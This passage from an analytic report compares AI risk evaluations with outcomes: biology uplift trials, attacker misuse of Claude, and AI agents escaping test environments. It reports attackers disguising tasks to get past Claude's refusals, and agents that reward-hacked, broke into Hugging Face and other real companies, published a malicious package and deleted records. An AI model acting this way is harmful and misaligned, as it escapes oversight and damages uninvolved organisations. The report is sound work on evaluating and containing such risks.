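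The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the ratio of accuracies is 1.6 but the odds ratio is 4. Someone who mistook 4.16 for a ratio of accuracies and applied it to a task that novices already get right half the time would predict an accuracy of 208%. A 3.4-fold gain in accuracy is still large, so the distinction matters mostly when comparing the study with others that report a ratio of success rates.

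It is less certain how far the result extends to other novices, because six of the eight test sets relied on the same ten people. Participants also knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

An automated analysis of written comments found that nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards. Some of them may have had trouble without mentioning it. The analysis also found AI refusals in the comments of 22% of participants who had no AI, which suggests that it is not very reliable.

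### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and about half were in biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

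Three of the tasks formed a core workflow that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. The tasks were separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and try each task as often as they liked.

The design removed several common sources of error. The researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the work began, so they could not pick a more favourable one afterwards. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples. The AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran without safety classifiers, so safeguards were less likely to hide what they could do. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly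 assigned to groups.

Four people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

The results on individual tasks were somewhat better for AI, with more people succeeding with it at four of the five. The most promising result was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and the group with AI finished about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. But this was one of several comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck.

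Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is probably the best single estimate of the effect, but the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and the interval ranges from a modest setback to a large benefit.

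The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with AI. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps are cumulative. A person who never starts a task misses every step in it, so an early lead can show up again at each later step. People with AI were more likely to start, which explains at least part of the pattern.

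### What nine completions can show

Only nine participants in the trial finished, so a few people could have changed the result. If four more of the 77 participants with AI had finished, their success rate would have doubled to 10.4%, and AI would have appeared to raise success by more than half.

The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting completions by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that a trial of this size would very probably have detected. But only 6.6% succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

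The trial did rule out a very large absolute gain. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% interval for the gain runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so the forecast was far too high. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval for the ratio. They clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with AI, but it is still unknown whether they overestimated the multiplier.

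For biosecurity, the number of people who can finish probably matters more than the multiplier. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They evidently expected much of the laboratory uplift not to translate into harm, but nobody has tested this judgement.

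A risk model that multiplied the trial's success rates for separate tasks would also have underestimated how many novices completed all of them. In the group without AI, about 55% succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. Multiplying these rates predicts that 1.2% would complete all three, but 6.6% did, about five times as many. The tasks were not independent, because nobody could attempt the last one without first growing cells, and people who managed one difficult task were probably more likely to manage another.

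### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested similar AI models with people who had little relevant experience, and participants in both rarely succeeded without AI. AI helped a great deal in one study but had no clear effect in the other.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and coding on a computer | Tasks in a physical laboratory |
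| Time available | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours in total |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Ratio of success rates | About 3.4 | 0.79 for the core workflow, 1.42 in the pooled estimate |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 (odds ratio) | 0.24 to 2.62, and 0.74 to 2.62 in the pooled estimate |

Low statistical power can explain some of the gap. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the lower end of the computer study's interval corresponds to a 2.4-fold rise in accuracy. The interval for the pooled laboratory estimate extends to 2.62, so the same true effect could just fit both studies. But the computer study's estimate would then have to be far too high and the laboratory trial's far too low, which is not very likely.

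One popular explanation is that people used the models badly, and there is good evidence that they did. In the computer study, models working alone often outscored the novices who had access to them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the novices were not using the models as well as they could. Scale AI concludes in its summary of that study that risk depends on how effectively people work with a model as well as on the model's capability. In the laboratory study, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failing experiment. The participants with AI thought it less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

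The novices working at the computer also used the models badly, yet their accuracy more than tripled. Poor use can explain why both results fell short of what the models could do, but not why the laboratory result fell so much further short. In the laboratory, people who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Better prompting might still have helped, since the amount of text is a crude measure of skill.

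The difference in tasks is a more convincing explanation. When the task is to answer a question, a model can do all of it. In the computer study, about 80% of participants with AI asked it for direct answers, and a novice who copied a correct answer got the mark. In the laboratory, participants who got an answer from the model still had to carry out the physical work.

The computer study contains a hint of the same effect. Its one exception was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so there was less for AI to find. The task also had flawed instructions, so this result is weak evidence. People in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to search for information, and AI may have saved them time without giving them much they could not eventually have found themselves. That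 would fit with their faster progress at growing cells. This explanation is only partial, because on most of the computer tasks extra time did little to help people without AI.

### Hands-on skill and bad advice

Many people instead concluded from the laboratory trial that AI can't replace tacit knowledge. This is what people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to handle a sample or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work being done.

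But Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the people without AI managed it. The evidence that AI helped was also strongest for this task. AI appeared to help least with assembling DNA, which involves a good deal of planning on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They read the participants' conversations with the models and checked their lab notebooks, focusing on a planning decision that people had to make before they could assemble any DNA. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had made the decision correctly and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which would put the success rate for the hands-on part at 21%.

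According to the notebooks, many of the 56 participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, almost twice the 21% for all 56. The models had often given incorrect advice, so some failures that looked like poor lab technique were due to bad plans.

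The 41% is probably somewhat too high. People who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work, so those who planned badly might have done worse even with the right materials. Bad advice also doesn't explain why people with AI did no better than people with only the internet, unless the internet-only group planned better, but Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates. Still, the reanalysis undermines the claim that hands-on skill was the only important barrier.

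*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing from the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's inexperience. The trial supports this argument for growing cells. It gives less support for the workflow as a whole, since about 94% of novices failed to complete it in eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory that someone else had set up. A would-be attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials first, but might be more persistent than a paid volunteer.

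### Would newer models help more?

The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and several generations of models have followed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that the older models performed much worse than the 2026 models on badly written prompts. Novices tend to write poor prompts and struggle to spot errors, so both findings suggest that repeating the trial with newer models could show more uplift.

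In the group with AI, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task. If a better model had steered all of them to a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, by a rough calculation about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. But only 14 people in that group produced the virus, so at most 14 could have completed the core workflow. That would be 18% of the group, nearly three times the rate without AI. The real figure would probably be lower, unless the better model also helped with the other tasks. Correcting one kind of mistake could therefore turn an apparent null result into a large effect, although most novices would still fail.

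Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest evidence from people comes from trials in which they wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes PhD-level biologists who planned work related to biological threats. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, significantly higher than the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable. This suggests that AI now helps trained people plan, but it doesn't show how far they would get in a laboratory.

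Newer benchmarks try to come closer to laboratory work. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point of a decision and asked them what to do next. This test, from the company Gamow Labs, is separate from the older LAB-Bench. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the relevant knowledge, which suggests that they failed to apply it. The scoring was based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The projects, which were in drug discovery and genomics, were also probably harder to plan than a novice's first experiments.

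OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older benchmarks, built from the polished charts and images in scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers already have the hands-on skills that novices lack, so inexperience can't be the whole reason AI helps less there.

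None of these tests can replace another trial. METR proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict anything. Companies often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models appeared during Active Site's trial. A delay in getting trial results may be tolerable when a company controls access to its model and can tighten the safeguards later, but it is harder to accept for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it.

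The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR therefore sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. A repeat would also need more participants or tasks that more novices can finish. Otherwise, it might again produce too few completions to detect a real effect. It also would not assess the threat from trained biologists, who start with more of the skills an attack requires. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define, and the research itself could be dangerous.

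## How attackers have used AI models, compared with cyber evaluations

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but criminals and spies break into computers every day, and some now use AI. AI companies can see part of what these attackers ask for, and security firms keep lists of the software flaws that attackers exploit. We can therefore compare cyber evaluations with what attackers later did, although the records are incomplete and mostly come from companies with an interest in the conclusion.

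### What the tests measure

Capture-the-flag exercises use systems built for the exercise, while other tests use flaws from real software. CyberGym gives the model a description of one of 1,507 past flaws, and the model has to use the flaw to make the program crash. ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, is harder because the model has to get its own code running on the target, though the standard protections are switched off. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, and the model has to move through them to reach a goal such as control of the whole network.

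*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Most test whether a model can write exploits, often giving it a description of the flaw, and only one concerns defence. Finding an unknown flaw is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish between the best models.

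These tests fit an attacker who has a target but lacks the skill to exploit it, leaves the whole job to an AI agent, and faces nobody defending the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on its own cyber ranges and concluded that the model can exploit systems with weak security. AISI left testing on ranges with hardened machines and active monitoring for future work.

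Scores on cyber evaluations have risen quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

### Adoption and impact

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco argue that capability scores alone cannot measure risk. They start from standard risk assessment, which identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some information about frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But they may not adopt the tool, and a benchmark does not measure the damage if they do.

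Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI if it makes an operation cheaper, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who these attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people it enables to attack who couldn't before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. AI models write fluent emails at almost no cost, so phishing gangs had good reason to use them once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains hurt phishers more than AI-written emails helped them, writing was probably not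 what limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. In that case, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

The general argument has held up better than the example. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written after the Mythos announcement, cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had acknowledged that attackers might simply be slow to adopt AI.

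They also built a test with 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, and judged that this kind of help posed only a moderate risk. None of the questions covered lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one computer to others on the same network. In Anthropic's records of misuse, lateral movement was the strongest sign of a dangerous user.

### What banned users were doing

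*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions.

Most users wanted help preparing an attack. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 of the 832 users (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Between the first and second halves of the year, their use shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

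The assessed risk changed more. Guru and colleagues scored each user from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 may not represent everyone Anthropic banned, let alone those it never caught.

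Users who attempted lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill predicted the rest of the score poorly, with a correlation of 0.28, which means that it explained about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was also a poor predictor. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk users used more than 30.

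Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous users. The espionage group had built software around Claude that linked the stages of an attack, so that the model could carry out one stage and decide what to do next. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about lateral movement. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts, and they rely mainly on the espionage group. Their score also includes the model's contribution to the harm, so users who hand most of an attack to the model tend to score high.

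A high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score rather than multiplying them, so that someone who builds working malware still stands out even if there is no known victim. This makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but the rise from 33% to 56% is therefore a measure of worrying behaviour and can't show whether evaluations predict damage.

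Judging by the records, cyber ranges seem to deserve the most attention. Capture-the-flag exercises and exploit tests cover skills that an attacker needs to get into a system. Cyber ranges also test what the model can do once inside and whether it can link the steps, so they come closest to the behaviour that Guru and colleagues associate with the highest risk.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

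Anthropic detected the group with the maximum score in mid-September 2025 and disclosed the campaign two months later. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

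Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. They got past Claude's refusals by disguising the purpose of the work. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as a stolen secret.

Anthropic had recently argued that AI models had become useful to attackers as well as defenders. Its evidence included evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. The evaluations suggested that models could carry out attacks, and the campaign showed this prediction was correct, because attackers used a model to do so. However, Anthropic had also based its warning on real attacks it had been tracking, and the campaign's damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

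### What attackers did next

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The main cyber cases involved very different attackers.

| Attackers | Main uses of AI | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Phishing, data theft, and rebuilding malware after security software detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted |
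| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Searching for exposed passwords and access keys, and stealing data in bulk | Data from about 200 organisations taken through one software provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Continuous searches for unknown flaws, reconnaissance and break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted |
| One French-speaking activist | Reconnaissance, break-ins and a search engine for stolen personal data | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |
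| A Russian-speaking criminal | Break-ins at AI companies to steal access keys | About 30 companies attacked in four days |

All of these operations relied on methods that defenders already knew, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing. In Anthropic's assessment, AI changed the economics of the attacks by letting one person do work that had required a team. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

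Two of the cases also resemble what exploit tests are designed to detect. The Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites. In these cases the exploit tests predicted the right kind of harm, though it occurred on a small scale.

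Several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step, so greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm. The cases in Anthropic's report show what attackers can do with AI, but Anthropic selected the most notable ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

### Which models they used

The cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. So the models with the most alarming test results were largely absent from the misuse that Anthropic detected.

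Restricted access is part of the explanation. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, about four months into the period, and initially gave it only to selected organisations. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", meant to let defenders use the model before attackers can. At least one attacker, the criminal who targeted AI companies, wanted something better than the public models and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release version of Claude, but all of them failed.

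Restricted access does not explain the absence of Fable, which has ordinary users. Its safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have had too little time with it. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and it cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models. Or attackers may not have needed a better model. If Opus is good enough to run a large data theft with stolen passwords, keeping Mythos away from criminals prevents less harm than its test scores suggest.

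In October 2026, Anthropic expanded vetted cybersecurity teams' access to versions of its models with fewer safeguards, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports. If misuse of the strongest models remains rare as more people get access, that will be better evidence that the safeguards work.

### What happened after Mythos

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as far better than earlier models at both finding and exploiting software flaws. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and launched Project Glasswing, which offered companies and open-source projects up to $100 million in credits to search their own software for flaws before attackers did. Anthropic warned that if attackers had such a model before defenders had fixed the flaws, it could help them hijack systems, disrupt operations or steal data.

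The evidence supports the claim about exploits well. In Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is only weak evidence about what would happen if Mythos were widely available. Some sceptics had cited that launch because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, but some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The version that Glasswing participants received was much better at building exploits.

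The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library that AI tools had already checked.

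Fixing the flaws has been harder than finding them. By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examines Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software. Of the 37,966 findings, VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed, or 0.6%. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

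That percentage makes the repair work look worse than it is. The German news site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders cannot see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Still, volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have limited time to check reports. In November, Anthropic shortened its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The shorter deadlines press maintainers to act quickly, but a flaw that becomes public before it is fixed is easier to attack.

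So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Mythos found. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two, about 0.5%. This suggests that disclosing flaws through Glasswing has not yet given attackers many new ways to break in. It does not show what would happen if attackers had Mythos themselves.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attackers the company had seen with a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that they were criminals who planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but that errors in their work probably got in the way. Google alerted the software's makers, who issued a patch. Cyber evaluations are meant to give warning of this kind of attack, but in this case the harm may never have happened.

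### Did twice as many flaws mean twice as many attacks?

By November 13, 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new software flaws for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to AI-assisted searching, but says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

If the number of recorded flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, the number they exploit doubles too, so a steady percentage should not be reassuring. The more important question is whether the share has stayed the same.

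The share of recorded flaws known to be exploited fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose by 45%, but the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495.

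Those figures are far from a doubling. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its list in 2025, so it would have to add 1,768 in 2026 to double that number. At the pace of the first half, it would add about 990. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several lists, including VulnCheck's, shows 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months, roughly the same pace. If attackers had exploited 1.4% of the 100,222 flaws, the total would already be about 1,400. Unless attacks surged in the autumn, the 1.4% reported in November is probably a first-half figure that no longer holds.

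The number of exploited flaws is also a better guide to harm than the percentage. The percentage divides the flaws first seen exploited in a given period by the flaws recorded in that period, although many of the exploited flaws are older. The number of recorded flaws also grows for reasons unrelated to AI. More organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which is why Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions structural changes in reporting.

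That number depends on who is counting. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month, a much steeper rise than VulnCheck's. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts Google's increase at almost 100%. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, so the two companies are evidently counting different things.

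Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that are already public, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. It thinks they may be using AI to study patches and announcements. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within the week. This differs from the usual threat model because the AI's skill at finding flaws contributed to the attacks even though the people using it were trying to help.

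Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But the data cover only disclosed flaws. If attackers find a flaw with AI and keep it secret, it won't appear in the data until a defender discovers the attack. Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the figures for 2026 will grow.

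None of these counts measures the number of victims, and no public statistic isolates the damage that AI adds. If a criminal uses AI to attack ten times as many companies through the same flaw, the number of exploited flaws stays the same. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may not exploit a flaw at all, and many of the break-ins in Anthropic's cases began that way. CSIS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, but that number would rise as existing attackers adopted AI, even if they attacked no more often.

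### Preparing for the wrong attacks

In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Jiwon Lim, a former intern at CSIS, argues that AI mainly makes existing attacks faster and cheaper, so defenders who fixate on AI-powered zero-days risk "preparing for the wrong fight". In Lim's view, AI helps mid-level groups the most, because they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff for large operations. Lim's example is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one person directed every stage of the attack and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and write exploits faster.

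John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, thinks the predicted attacks have started. When Google disclosed its zero-day case, Greenberg writes, Hultquist told reporters, "There's a misconception that the AI vulnerability race is imminent," and said it has "already begun". Anthropic later published two cases that support this view, the Chinese-speaking group's search for zero-days and the activist's new exploit.

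Lim is right about methods, since even the most ambitious operations in Anthropic's September report relied mainly on familiar ones. But the CSIS article also calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", and that judgement was soon out of date. The same Anthropic report found that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described, and that anyone could download software for running such attacks. The attackers used familiar methods but gave AI more autonomy, so cyber ranges, which test whether a model can carry out an operation from start to finish, were a better guide to these attacks than tests of exploit writing.

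The disagreement matters less to defenders than to the people who design evaluations. CSIS recommends faster patching, better protection of accounts, and networks that stop an intruder from spreading. These measures help against both stolen passwords and zero-days. For evaluation designers, if attackers benefit mainly from cheap labour, a useful test would measure how many break-ins one person can manage with a model, what each one costs, and how the results change when somebody is defending the network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had already recommended economic measures of this kind.

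Once criminals can freely use models as capable as Mythos, attacks through previously unknown flaws should rise sharply if Hultquist is right, whereas Lim's view implies that break-ins would multiply while the methods stayed much the same. Google's figures for the first eight months of 2026 show rapid growth in attacks on known flaws, which fits Lim's account better, but attackers did not yet appear to have Mythos.

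## AI agents that caused security incidents without an attacker

In 2026, several AI companies found that their own agents had broken into the computers of other organisations, which nobody had told them to attack. Cyber evaluations had shown that the models had the necessary skills, and several of the break-ins happened during such evaluations. Most safeguards were meant to stop malicious users from exploiting those skills, but no malicious user was involved in these incidents.

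### A test that spread to a real company

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

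The cyber evaluations predicted the agents' skill well. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The breach is unusually direct evidence of the evaluations' external validity, because the agents found unknown flaws in the systems of a working company with its own security team.

The scores did not indicate why the agents would break into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes much of the incident to reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend) and to the agents' persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some adopted goals that others had suggested. Breaking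 into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

A propensity test would probably have given some warning. In the decoy test OpenAI published in September, Sol attacked nearby infrastructure more than half the time. OpenAI has also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. The reduced safeguards and very hard tasks meant to bring out the model's full skill also made it much more dangerous to test.

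Human error played a large part, although nobody had left the internet open by mistake. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not learn how significant this was. OpenAI also had not extended its monitoring to these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

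### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth that the first search had missed. In each case, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise from the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

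| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and entered a security company's live database |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real |
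| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task |

PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three organisations it knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

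The cyber scores had correctly shown that these models could break into computers. But in the first three incidents the models used only basic techniques, so tests of rare skills such as exploiting browsers were little help in judging the danger. In July, Anthropic judged that the most serious damage came from Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models it had identified by then. This is only weak evidence against using scores to rank models by risk, because the damage depended partly on which real company happened to share a name with a fictional one.

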